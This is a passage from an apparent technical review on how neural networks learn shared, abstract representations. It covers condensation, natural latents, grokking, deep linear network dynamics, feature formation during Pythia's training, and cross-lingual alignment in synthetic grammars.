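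Gillen and Daniel C (2026) give two conditions for this in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*. Any single answer must determine every latent variable that carries its tag, and latent variables may depend on each other only through the ones above them. The example meets the first condition because "violin" alone reveals that the topic is music. It meets the second because the remaining bits are independent given the topic.

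Eisenstat's main result is that efficient coders agree. If two people each find a perfect condensation of the same data, then any latent variable in the first person's version, together with all those above it, determines the corresponding group in the second person's version, and vice versa. Individual latent variables need not match. For example, one person might write 0 for "violin" and "pan" and 1 for "drum" and "spoon", while the other writes 0 for "violin" and "spoon" and 1 for "drum" and "pan". Neither bit alone gives any information about the other, but each determines the other once the topic is known.

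Eisenstat also proved an approximate version for imperfect scores, in which recovering one person's concept may take a somewhat larger group of the other's latent variables. It is still an open question how much this guarantees for realistic data. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat expects a one-to-one match when latent variables differ enough in which data they cover, and otherwise a looser match in which a few of one person's latent variables determine each of the other's. In a picture of a tree, for example, one latent variable might hold the tree's rough position and others the details of its branches, but if a branch is nearly as large as the tree, the boundary between them is unclear. Eisenstat would like examples that are less artificial than his current ones, and considers parts of his current definition arbitrary. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*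 (2026) connects this work to storage costs by proving that a score close to the minimum implies all of his conditions except one about size.

Some data have no good condensation. Take two random bits and a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, as in the second process that Shai and colleagues used. Together they contain only 2 bits of information. But knowing one bit doesn't help predict either of the others, so no two have a common part to store once, and storing all three separately takes 3 bits. The theory also leaves out the work of computing an answer from the notebooks. And if visitors could ask only one question each, storing every answer whole would be just as good, as the last column of the table shows. Demski notes that sharing would then be worthwhile only if storage were penalized.

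### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask a closely related question about two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. When can Alice be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever it is? She can be sure exactly when hers, Λ, meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

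Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common, so once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about one observation from the other. The bias of a die mediates between rolls, but Alice can't work it out from a single roll. Redundancy means that she can work out Λ from each observation alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it. Temperature meets both conditions for two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, and so does the topic in the three-word example.

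The example also shows why the guarantee holds. If Bob's latent variable left the topic uncertain, the first and second words would still always agree on the topic, so they would not be independent given his latent variable, and it would fail to mediate. Bob's latent variable must therefore determine the topic, though it may contain more. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either the first word or the second as his latent variable. Both choices mediate, so Alice's latent variable must be recoverable from either word alone. Two natural latents for the same observations therefore determine each other. Small violations of the conditions lead only to small errors. If "pan" occasionally appeared in a music text as the name of a steel drum, one word would no longer always identify the topic, but the result would still hold approximately.

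A natural latent is a single variable that all the observations have in common, and many data sets have none. Condensation allows a hierarchy of latent variables, in which some cover all the observations, some cover a few and some cover only one. Gillen and Daniel C show that the agreement of natural latents is a special case of the agreement of condensations. A good condensation also yields a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of observations. All but one of the group's observations are enough to recover this latent, but a single observation may not be.

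Both theories concern people or machines that already have good models, and neither explains how training would produce one. One set of latent variables can also determine another through any function, however complicated, so two networks could have latent variables that determine each other but lack coordinate alignment, or even geometric similarity.

### When the data exceed a model's capacity

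A network has a fixed number of weights, so storing one thing leaves less capacity for others. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information small language models can hold. They measure memorisation by how much access to the model shortens a text's description. To exclude general knowledge, they first trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits, and learning one doesn't help with any other.

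When trained on few sequences, the models memorised all of them. As Morris and colleagues added more, the total amount memorised rose to a plateau. Across models with between about 100,000 and 20 million weights, the plateau was roughly 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average by only 9 per cent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, since models trained with a better method might store more.

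Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If a model of that size could also store 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Memorising each text separately could then account for only a tiny part of what such a model learns.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the information the models held about specific samples rose until the data filled their capacity, then fell as the dataset grew. Performance on new text got worse as the data approached capacity and improved quickly beyond it. They suggest, as "one theory", that a model that cannot store every sample must share information between samples. The timing fits this theory, but they measured prediction errors and description lengths, not internal representations. A larger dataset is also better evidence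 about language in general, which would help even a model with spare capacity.

### Grokking and circuit efficiency

The gain is easier to see in arithmetic, where researchers know what the common structure is. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed value p, as hours do on a clock, so with p = 12, 9 + 5 = 2. With p = 113, there are 12,769 ordered pairs, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network can memorise the answer to each training pair, or it can learn a general method. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out the method in one such network, which represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. A memorised table gets longer with every training pair, while the same rotations work for all of them.

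Power and colleagues had reported in 2022 that networks on such tasks often reach perfect training accuracy early but stay near chance on the test data for a long time before improving to near-perfect accuracy, a pattern they called grokking. Varma and colleagues explained it in 2023 as competition between two circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. The general circuit forms more slowly than the memorising one but is more efficient, meaning that it gives equally strong outputs with smaller weights.

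Efficiency matters because of weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This works much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is the square of the weight norm. Suppose, for illustration, that the memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 to give the right answers confidently and the general circuit needs only 5. The penalties are then 100 and 25. Once the general circuit has begun to form, training can lower the penalty by strengthening the general circuit and letting the memorising one shrink, even though the training answers were already correct.

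This account predicts a critical dataset size. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, while the general circuit needs weights of about the same size however many pairs there are. Below the critical size, memorising therefore needs smaller weights, and weight decay does not push the network away from it. Varma and colleagues also predicted and found the reverse of grokking, in which a network that had generalised fell back to memorising when they continued its training on too few pairs.

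### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support the idea of a minimum dataset size. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), all 16 networks trained on 25 per cent of the pairs memorised them, and none generalised in the time allowed, though a longer run might have changed that. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which data beyond the minimum often made generalisation faster. It also cites experiments on another task in which networks generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn a larger one in the same time. The efficiency of the final solution cannot explain that failure.

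Weight norms also behave much as the theory predicts when training includes weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm fell during the delay. How fast it fell predicted when a network would generalise, but its size at memorisation did not. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that six different configurations generalised near the bottom of a decline in the norm.

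But no particular norm seems to be necessary. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, for a given task and strength of weight decay, networks generalised at nearly the same norm each time, but that this norm rose from about 49 to 63 when weight decay was ten times weaker. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm kept rising. The paper presents this as a counterexample to Varma and colleagues. The result shows that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm. However, efficiency is the strength of the output relative to the norm, so the general circuit could still have been the more efficient one even as the total norm rose.

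A falling norm could also be a result of generalisation, since a network that has found a general method can shrink its other weights without losing accuracy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this possibility and also proposes that small weights may help a network learn new features, because a training step of a given size changes them by a larger proportion. In its experiments, networks generalised quickly and consistently when the researchers kept the norm from shrinking by repeatedly rescaling the weights to their original norm. Weight decay may therefore speed up grokking partly by increasing the proportional change at each step, as well as by favouring efficient circuits.

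### Why networks do not always find the shorter description

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether networks generalise because they run out of room to memorise. They applied the capacity measurement of Morris and colleagues to small transformers learning modular division, and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight, far below the figure for language models. The smallest networks that solved the task had slightly less capacity than they would have needed to memorise the training answers, so they had found a more compact solution. But somewhat larger networks also generalised without any delay, even though they had ample room to memorise, so lack of space cannot be why they generalised.

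Song and Ye's explanation is a race. They measured how long networks took to generalise on the real task and how long they took to memorise random answers with the same number of bits. Memorising time depended mainly on the fraction f of the network's capacity that the answers would fill:

memorising time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) passes through the data

A network that needs a tenth of its capacity to memorise the training examples takes about 37 passes to do so, and one that needs half takes about 3,100. Small networks therefore generalise before they could have memorised, while large ones memorise first and grok later. Across ten values of p, the network size at which memorising and generalising took equally long had a correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, although it was typically about 48 per cent too high. The fitted curves also predicted that no network size would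 grok consistently for p above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. On this account, a network first learns whichever solution training reaches sooner. The general solution may come first because many examples share it and push the weights in the same direction, not because its description is shorter.

Training can miss a short description of its data, and the random sequences of Morris and colleagues are an extreme case. Computers normally produce such data with a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The program and seed then describe the whole dataset in far fewer bits than the models used, yet the models memorised the sequences token by token. Training adjusts weights gradually, and a partly correct guess at the generator predicts the next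 token no better than chance, so partial progress towards the generator doesn't improve the model's predictions.

The training procedure can keep a network from settling on a general solution that it could otherwise learn. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition under different learning rules. Those trained with ordinary backpropagation generalised. Those trained with feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections instead of the network's own weights, fitted the training pairs but scored near zero on the test for 15,000 passes. The proposed explanation is that weight decay normally removes weight that doesn't affect the training answers, but a learning signal that differs from the true gradient can keep restoring it. Across nine configurations with three runs each, the amount of this leftover weight separated the networks that generalised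 from those that did not, with no overlap.

Weight decay is also an imperfect way to favour short descriptions, because it penalises the size of weights rather than the number of bits or copies. A unit that reads a value through one connection of weight 1 adds 1 to the squared penalty. If it reads the same value from four identical units through weights of 0.25, those connections add only 0.25. The extra units need incoming weights, which add to the penalty, but weight decay does not reliably remove the duplication, and some networks keep redundant copies. Solutions that generalise can also differ in how widely they spread a computation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares a concentrated circuit for modular addition with a more distributed one, and the distributed circuit kept working after a larger share of its units was deleted.

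## In what order does training find common structure?

Song and Ye's explanation of grokking depends on which solution training reaches first. For most networks, researchers have to run the training to find out, but they can calculate the answer for deep linear networks, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs without applying a nonlinear function. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives exact formulas for how these networks learn. They first learn patterns that link many items to many properties, and they learn the details of single items last.

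### The modes of an item-property table

Suppose a network takes in one of four living things and must output its properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues use the same four items with a shorter list of properties. As in Hinton's family-tree network, each item has its own input unit, so nothing in the input makes a canary more like a salmon than like an oak. The input x passes through one set of weights, W₁, to a hidden layer and through another, W₂, to the output, so the output is W₂W₁x. The hidden layer changes how the network learns, but not what it can compute, since a single set of weights equal to W₂W₁ would give the same output.

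Singular value decomposition rewrites the table Y as a sum of modes:

Y = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ

Each mode pairs a pattern over the items, v, with a pattern over the properties, u, and its singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. In this table, we can find the singular values by counting shared properties. Every item has three properties. It shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom and one with each member of the other kingdom. The item pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) treats all items alike, so all the counts are added and s² = 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) contrasts animals with plants, so the counts for the other kingdom are subtracted and s² = 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. Contrasting the canary with the salmon gives s² = 3 − 2 = 1, and so does contrasting the oak with the rose.

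### How fast each mode grows

During training, W₂W₁ is a sum of these same modes, but with a changing strength a(t) in place of each s. If the weights start small, the learning rate is low and the inputs are uncorrelated, each strength follows an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the starting strength, and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and, in this example, the number of items. The curve follows from the growth rule da/dt = (2/τ) a (s − a). The factor a appears because backpropagation multiplies the adjustment to each layer by the weights in the other layer. A weak mode therefore grows slowly at first, then faster as both layers strengthen, and levels off as a approaches s.

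To find when a mode reaches half its final strength, set a(t) = s/2. This gives e^(2st/τ) = s/a₀ − 1, so

t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, the four modes reach half strength at these times:

| Mode | Singular value | Half-time |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all four items | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

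A network with only one layer of weights would show no such order. If its weights started at zero, all its modes would reach half strength at the same time, about 0.69τ. Smaller starting weights make the deep network's stages more distinct because they lengthen the wait before each mode's rise but not the rise itself.

The network's predictions for the salmon show what it knows at each stage, if we treat the stages as fully separate:

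| Modes learned so far | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mode | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Common mode and kingdoms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All modes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network's predictions are averages over smaller and smaller groups, first all living things, then animals, then salmon alone. In between, the network makes an error that no training example supports. Its predicted value for whether a salmon can fly rises from nearly 0 to about 0.38 at 2.6τ, then falls back to 0. The value never reaches 0.5 because the stages overlap. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's belief that worms have bones, and prove that a network with one layer of weights never goes through such a phase.

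The hidden layer goes through the same stages. An item's coordinate for each mode is √a(t) times its entry in the pattern v. Early on, the four items have almost the same hidden state. The animals then separate from the plants, and finally the individual items separate from each other. In the final, factored representation, the canary and the salmon have the same coordinates for the common mode and for their kingdom, but differ in a third. These coordinates are only fixed up to a rotation, so two networks that start from different small weights end up with similar geometry but not necessarily aligned coordinates.

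The network learns the distinctions with the largest singular values first, and these are not always the broadest. The broadest distinctions do come first in data that Saxe and colleagues generated by passing properties down an evolutionary tree with occasional changes along the branches. But the researchers also constructed hierarchies in which narrower categories have larger singular values because neighbouring categories differ greatly. A property such as sex, which cuts across the animal and plant kingdoms, can get a mode of its own. In the version published in 2019, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli report that correlations between inputs speed up learning if they match the distinctions that matter for the task and slow it down if they don't.

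### Why shared pathways win

In the four-item network, everything passes through the same hidden layer, so some sharing is hard to avoid. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks that could also solve their task with separate pathways. The task is a little like translating between M languages. The network has M groups of input units and M groups of output units, and it must learn the same mapping from every input group to every output group, a total of M² routes.

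The researchers used gated deep linear networks, in which gates switch parts of the network on or off for each example and the active parts compute linearly. They set the gates themselves so that only the relevant input and output weights were on for each route, while the hidden weights between them were always on.

The adjustment to a weight is a sum over all the routes that use it. With M = 10 and all 100 routes in training, 10 routes use each input weight, while all 100 use a shared hidden weight. If each route had its own hidden pathway, only one route would use each hidden weight, which would grow a hundredth as fast given the same weights and errors elsewhere. In a network that contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one grows first. As it reduces the error, the separate pathways have less error to learn from. Training therefore favours sharing, even though separate pathways would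 fit the training data equally well.

In one simulation, with M = 7, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen trained each input group with only four of the seven output groups. An item then produced the same hidden state whichever input group it came from, and the network was also correct on the 21 pairings of input and output groups it had not been trained on. The gates still held the information about which input group the item came from and which output group it should go to, so the hidden layer and the gates together formed a factored representation.

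Shared pathways dominate only under some conditions. In simulations with M = 10, they did so reliably only once training covered about 40 per cent of the routes. The threshold was similar for transformed images of handwritten digits and for transformed small photographs, with 10,000 and 1,600 routes respectively, but it may not hold for other tasks. Small starting weights were also necessary. Networks with large starting weights fitted the training routes but kept separate, nearly random representations for each input group, and failed on new routes. The biggest difference from a language model is that the researchers supplied the gates, whereas a language model has to learn when two inputs should use the same pathway.

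### When a concept gets a single direction

A shared pathway still leaves open whether the network encodes a concept along the same direction in every context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned*, found exact solutions for how this alignment changes during training. In their basic example, the inputs are red or blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average hidden vector for red circles from the average for red squares gives the direction of shape among red items, u_red, and the blue items give u_blue in the same way. Their measure, which they call abstraction, is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

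α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. Abstraction therefore measures coordinate alignment for one concept, and it predicts how well a probe transfers. Suppose a shape probe is trained on red items and tested on blue ones, after centring the blue items to remove any overall shift. If the averages for blue squares and blue circles are six standard deviations apart, the probe's error is about 0.1 per cent at α = 1, 21 per cent at α = 0.27 and 50 per cent (chance) at α = 0.

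Yang and colleagues solved the case of a linear network with one hidden layer under two main assumptions. They assumed that the output weights are always the best possible ones for the current hidden layer, as if they learned much faster than the earlier weights. They also assumed that the statistics of the data stay the same if one swaps squares with circles or red with blue. The representation then splits into independent modes, including one for shape, one for colour and one for their interaction, which covers whatever depends on the particular combination. If ν is the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). With ν_x for the inputs and ν_y for the targets, abstraction ends at

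α_end = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and the final alignment is perfect. Next-word prediction can give a very different result for the earlier contexts about a cat or a dog in English or French. If "meows", "barks", "miaule" and "aboie" are four separate outputs and the inputs also have nothing in common, ν_x and ν_y are both 1. α_end is then 0, and the direction from dog to cat in English is at right angles to the one in French. Adding an output for a cat emoji and one for a dog emoji, each correct in both languages, lowers ν_y to 1/3 and raises α_end to 0.27. In this theory, the two languages can share one direction only if their inputs or targets overlap to some extent.

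Adding layers brings the alignment in the last hidden layer closer to that of the targets, which is 0.5 in the emoji example. With six hidden layers, the alignment in the last would be 0.44. Alignment at intermediate layers always lies between that of the inputs and that of the last hidden layer, so the theory cannot produce a peak in the middle layers. In language models, the similarity of translated sentences does peak in the middle layers. Although this is a different measure, the mismatch suggests that a theory with a single steady progression from input to output leaves out something about these models.

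Alignment can also be higher during training than at the end. If the shape mode is stronger than the interaction mode in the data (ν_x ν_y below 1), the shape mode grows first. While it dominates, the red and blue directions are nearly parallel. The interaction mode then catches up and alignment falls. The smaller the starting weights, the closer alignment gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. If training stopped while alignment was high, the network would look permanently aligned, even though more training would reduce the alignment.

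Yang and colleagues extended the theory to very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. With rectified linear units, the final alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and even perfectly separate labels no longer guarantee alignment. They also proved that, for the two kinds of nonlinearity they studied, the nonlinear step never improves a concept's alignment across contexts.

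They tested this last result on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, using 18 concepts in pairs of languages such as English and Spanish. Removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the measured activity improved alignment for all 18 concepts. Probes transferred equally well or better for 17, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. This supports the claim about nonlinear steps but does not test the account of training. The evidence for that account comes from small image networks, in which peak alignment fell with larger starting weights and final alignment rose with depth, as predicted.

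### Features across Pythia's training

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) applied the theory of modes to text. They replaced items and properties with a table of which words can follow which contexts. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The model separated animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data, but finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, took 40 to 200 passes. Their proof of this order covers only squared error, which language models do not normally use, and assumes that training can adjust each context's vector freely. They leave open how a transformer's layers affect the result.

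In larger models, researchers can look for features in copies saved during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this with 32 copies each of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that read the activity of all the copies of a model together. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per input but a separate direction for each copy. If a copy lacks a feature, the penalty on total feature strength shrinks the feature's direction there to nearly zero, so the lengths of the directions across copies show when in training the feature exists.

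Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, some abruptly and some slowly, and usually lasted through most of the saved copies. By then, the models had already learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase, which they compare to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's fitting and compression phases. The comparison is loose because Ge and colleagues tracked features and did not measure mutual information. Conklin and colleagues did measure it for the two phases in OLMo2.

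Simpler features tended to peak earlier. Ge and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so they account for only about 10 per cent of its variation. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In the smaller model, features for plural nouns formed before features that recognise phrases such as "near the desk". The model has to skip over that phrase to predict the correct verb in "The teachers near the desk are".

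*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that in a Pythia model with a billion weights, features that detected particular tokens developed into features for whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, even after the model's accuracy had levelled off. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) found that a language model learned parts of speech before topics. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that features for categories of meaning appear at clear thresholds of training time and model size.

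Pythia seems to learn in the opposite order from the four-item network, which first learns what all the items share and last learns what distinguishes individual items. This does not necessarily contradict the linear theory, which predicts that stronger patterns are learned first, because breadth is only one source of strength. Every item appears equally often in the four-item table, but some tokens are so frequent in text that a feature for one of them may improve prediction more than a feature for a broad but rarely useful category. Ge and colleagues did not calculate the singular values of Pythia's training text, so we cannot tell from their results whether features appear in the order the theory predicts.

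### What the linear theory leaves out

Linear networks cannot represent many of the functions that language models need, such as outputting 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Gates can solve this problem. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen gave each of the four possible inputs its own pathway, and the calculated learning curve closely matched that of an ordinary network with rectified linear units. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) also uses modules made from linear networks to analyse training in nonlinear networks. But to use this approach, researchers need to know which units are active for which inputs, and in a language model that changes as the model learns.

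Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, creates a further difficulty because the model has to learn which earlier tokens to use. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, a model can predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. Ge and colleagues found that features for such repetition, called induction features, mostly formed after previous-token features. Earlier work on attention explains this order. To find what followed "Harry" the first time, the model must already have a record, at each token, of the token before it. The linear theory doesn't include such a dependence because its modes grow independently. A table of which words follow which contexts doesn't capture the repetition rule, which applies to any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

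Rare structure is the hardest part to judge from the linear theory. A pattern that occurs a tenth as often gets about a tenth as much push from training, so a mode of strength 1 that would have reached half strength at 3.45τ takes roughly 34.5τ if it grows independently. In noisy data, a small category may never be learned at all. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli calculated that a linear network can only detect a category if

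SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f) > 1

where K_o and K_f are the numbers of items and properties in the category, N_o and N_f are the totals in the data, and SNR measures how much more often those properties occur inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties is large enough, but one with 30 of each is not.

These limits do not carry over directly to nonlinear networks. A linear hidden layer with too few units for all the modes keeps only the strongest. A nonlinear layer can instead use superposition, which works best for rare features. A language model may therefore keep rare features that a linear network of the same width would drop, although it still needs enough examples to learn them.

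## What must the training data contain for sharing to appear?

According to Yang and colleagues' theory, two languages can share a direction for a concept only if their inputs or targets overlap. Real languages overlap in many ways at once, such as through names, numbers, borrowed words and mixed-language texts, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Researchers have therefore built artificial data in which they control exactly what different sources share.

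### Two languages with one upper grammar

Doshi and colleagues generated sentences with a grammar they call the multilingual Random Hierarchy Model. Each sentence begins as a single symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces this symbol with an ordered pair of symbols, more rules replace each of those with a pair, and so on until the bottom row, which is the sentence. The main experiments used four levels of rules, so each sentence had 16 tokens. At each level, a language has 16 symbols, and each symbol has four rules, one of which is chosen at random. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the parent of any complete pair.

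The two languages share symbols and rules at the upper levels of the tree but have different ones at the lower levels. To make a sentence and its translation, Doshi and colleagues generated the upper part of the tree once and then completed it separately in each language. The upper symbols are latent variables that stand for the content, and everything below them is surface form. The researchers could control how closely related the languages were by changing the number of shared levels.

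### Up the tree and down again

The most accurate way to predict the next token in such a language is belief propagation, an algorithm that works out probabilities for the hidden symbols, first going up the tree and then coming down. A smaller grammar is enough to see how it works. Suppose every sentence expresses two ideas in order, and only two combinations occur, storm followed by flood and sun followed by drought. One language writes each idea as either of two word pairs:

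| Idea | Word pairs |
|---|---|
| Storm | "ka to" or "mi re" |
| Flood | "re ka" or "to mi" |
| Sun | "ka mi" or "to re" |
| Drought | "re mi" or "mi to" |

A reader has seen "ka to re" and wants to predict the fourth word. The pair "ka to" can only mean storm, but "re" could start a pair that means either flood or drought. Storm is always followed by flood, so the second idea must be flood. The only pair for flood that starts with "re" is "re ka", so the next word is "ka".

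A second language would express the same ideas in other words. The upward pass would start from those words but arrive at the same belief, storm, and the downward pass would go from there to flood. Only the last step would depend on the language again. That step also uses the word "re", so a network has to retain the word while it infers the ideas.

In the full grammar, belief propagation takes seven steps. Doshi and colleagues constructed a theoretical network that performs one step per layer and keeps the earlier results for later use. If the languages differ in the lowest two levels, its layers compute the following:

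| Layer | Direction | Belief about | Same symbols in both languages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | Current pair of tokens | No |
| 2 | Up | Current group of four | Yes |
| 3 | Up | Current group of eight | Yes |
| 4 | Down | Group of eight that contains the next token | Yes |
| 5 | Down | Group of four that contains the next token | Yes |
| 6 | Down | Pair that contains the next token | No |
| 7 | Down | Next token | No |

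Similarity between translations should therefore peak in the middle layers, which Yang and colleagues' theory could not explain. It should be imperfect even there, because those layers still carry language-specific information that the last steps need. It should also be higher for closely related languages. If the languages differ in three levels instead of two, only layers 3 and 4 compute beliefs about symbols that both languages use.

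Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on these languages, and the models behaved much as predicted. The Information Imbalance between translations was high near the input, fell in the middle layers and rose again near the output. The dip was deeper for closer languages. The researchers averaged the vectors over all tokens before comparing them. In natural language, Acevedo and colleagues found that such averaging inflates similarity most in the first and last layers, which would flatten a middle-layer peak in similarity rather than create one.

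A linear map from the transformers' layers to the theoretical network's layers also worked best between layers at corresponding stages of the computation. The match was closer when beliefs in the theoretical network faded by half at each layer after use than when they vanished at once. This is expected, because earlier information tends to persist in the residual stream. Doshi and colleagues chose this fading rate because it fitted well, but the overall pattern did not depend on it.

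Two transformers, each trained on only one of the languages, had similar curves. The two languages therefore need only have common structure for geometric similarity to appear, and no network has to be trained on both.

The amount of data matters because transformers learn this grammar from the bottom up. With few sentences, they learn only the lowest rules, and their representations of translations have little in common. Similarity appears once they have learned the first level that the languages share, and grows as they learn the levels above. In Pythia, too, features for single tokens tended to form before features that depend on wider context. When Doshi and colleagues held the total amount of data fixed and made one language rarer, similarity fell because the network learned fewer levels of that language.

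Common structure alone does not guarantee that similarity peaks in the middle layers. If every tree has the same shape, a network can skip working gradually down the tree and combine everything it has worked out in one final layer. Transformers that never saw mixed-language sentences tended to learn this shortcut, and their similarity was highest in the next-to-last layer. The transformers with a middle peak had trained on some mixed sentences, where a predictor also has to work out which language each part is in. In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues let each symbol produce either two or three others, so that the shape of the tree varied between sentences, as it does in natural languages. Similarity again peaked in the middle layers.

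### Removing what the previous layer already held

If middle layers mix new, abstract beliefs with old, language-specific ones, subtracting the old ones should make translations look more alike. Doshi and colleagues tested this with a quantity they call layerwise novelty. They used linear regression to predict each token's vector at layer k from its vector at the layer before, and kept the part that the regression could not predict:

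r⁽ᵏ⁾ = h⁽ᵏ⁾ − (h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾Wₖ + bₖ)

Here h⁽ᵏ⁾ is the vector at layer k, and Wₖ and bₖ are the fitted weights and constant. In the small grammar, suppose one layer holds only the words and the next holds the words and the idea. The regression can predict the words in the next layer, but not the idea if it depends on the combination of words. Subtracting the prediction from the next layer's vector then leaves mostly the idea.

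In the artificial languages, novelty lowered the Information Imbalance between translations in the first half of the network, including where it was lowest. It raised the imbalance in later layers, because by then the carried-over information includes the shared beliefs. Doshi and colleagues applied the same procedure to two pretrained language models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences from the European Parliament and their Romanian and Polish translations. Novelty gave a lower imbalance than the full vectors across most layers. The improvement also appeared in a third model, EuroLLM-9B, and with German and Finnish, generally in the intermediate layers. Subtracting one layer's vector from the next was less reliable.

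These results are valuable because the theory predicted them and the earlier measurements gave no particular reason to expect them. They do not show that language models perform belief propagation, since any network that keeps surface detail and adds abstract information to it could produce the same effect.

### Why alignment needs mixed sentences

Doshi and colleagues used probes for the symbols the languages share to test for coordinate alignment. When the training data contained only unmixed sentences, the probes transferred poorly from one language to the other, however many there were in the data. Nothing in that data led the network to give the two languages' patterns the same position or orientation.

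Sentences that mix languages make shared representations useful. Doshi and colleagues created them by replacing each phrase in a sentence with its translation with probability ε, where a phrase is everything below one of the lowest shared symbols. Suppose a sentence in the small grammar expresses "storm" in the first language and "flood" in the second. The network then has to predict "flood" in one language from "storm" in the other. Using the same direction for "storm" in both languages lets it apply a single rule.

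In earlier work on one language, researchers had found that a network needs to see a pair of elements together a sufficient number of times before it learns what they have in common. Pairs from different languages occur together only in mixed sentences, so their number grows with ε × P, where P is the number of training sentences. Alignment should therefore begin at a dataset size of

P_threshold ∝ 1/ε

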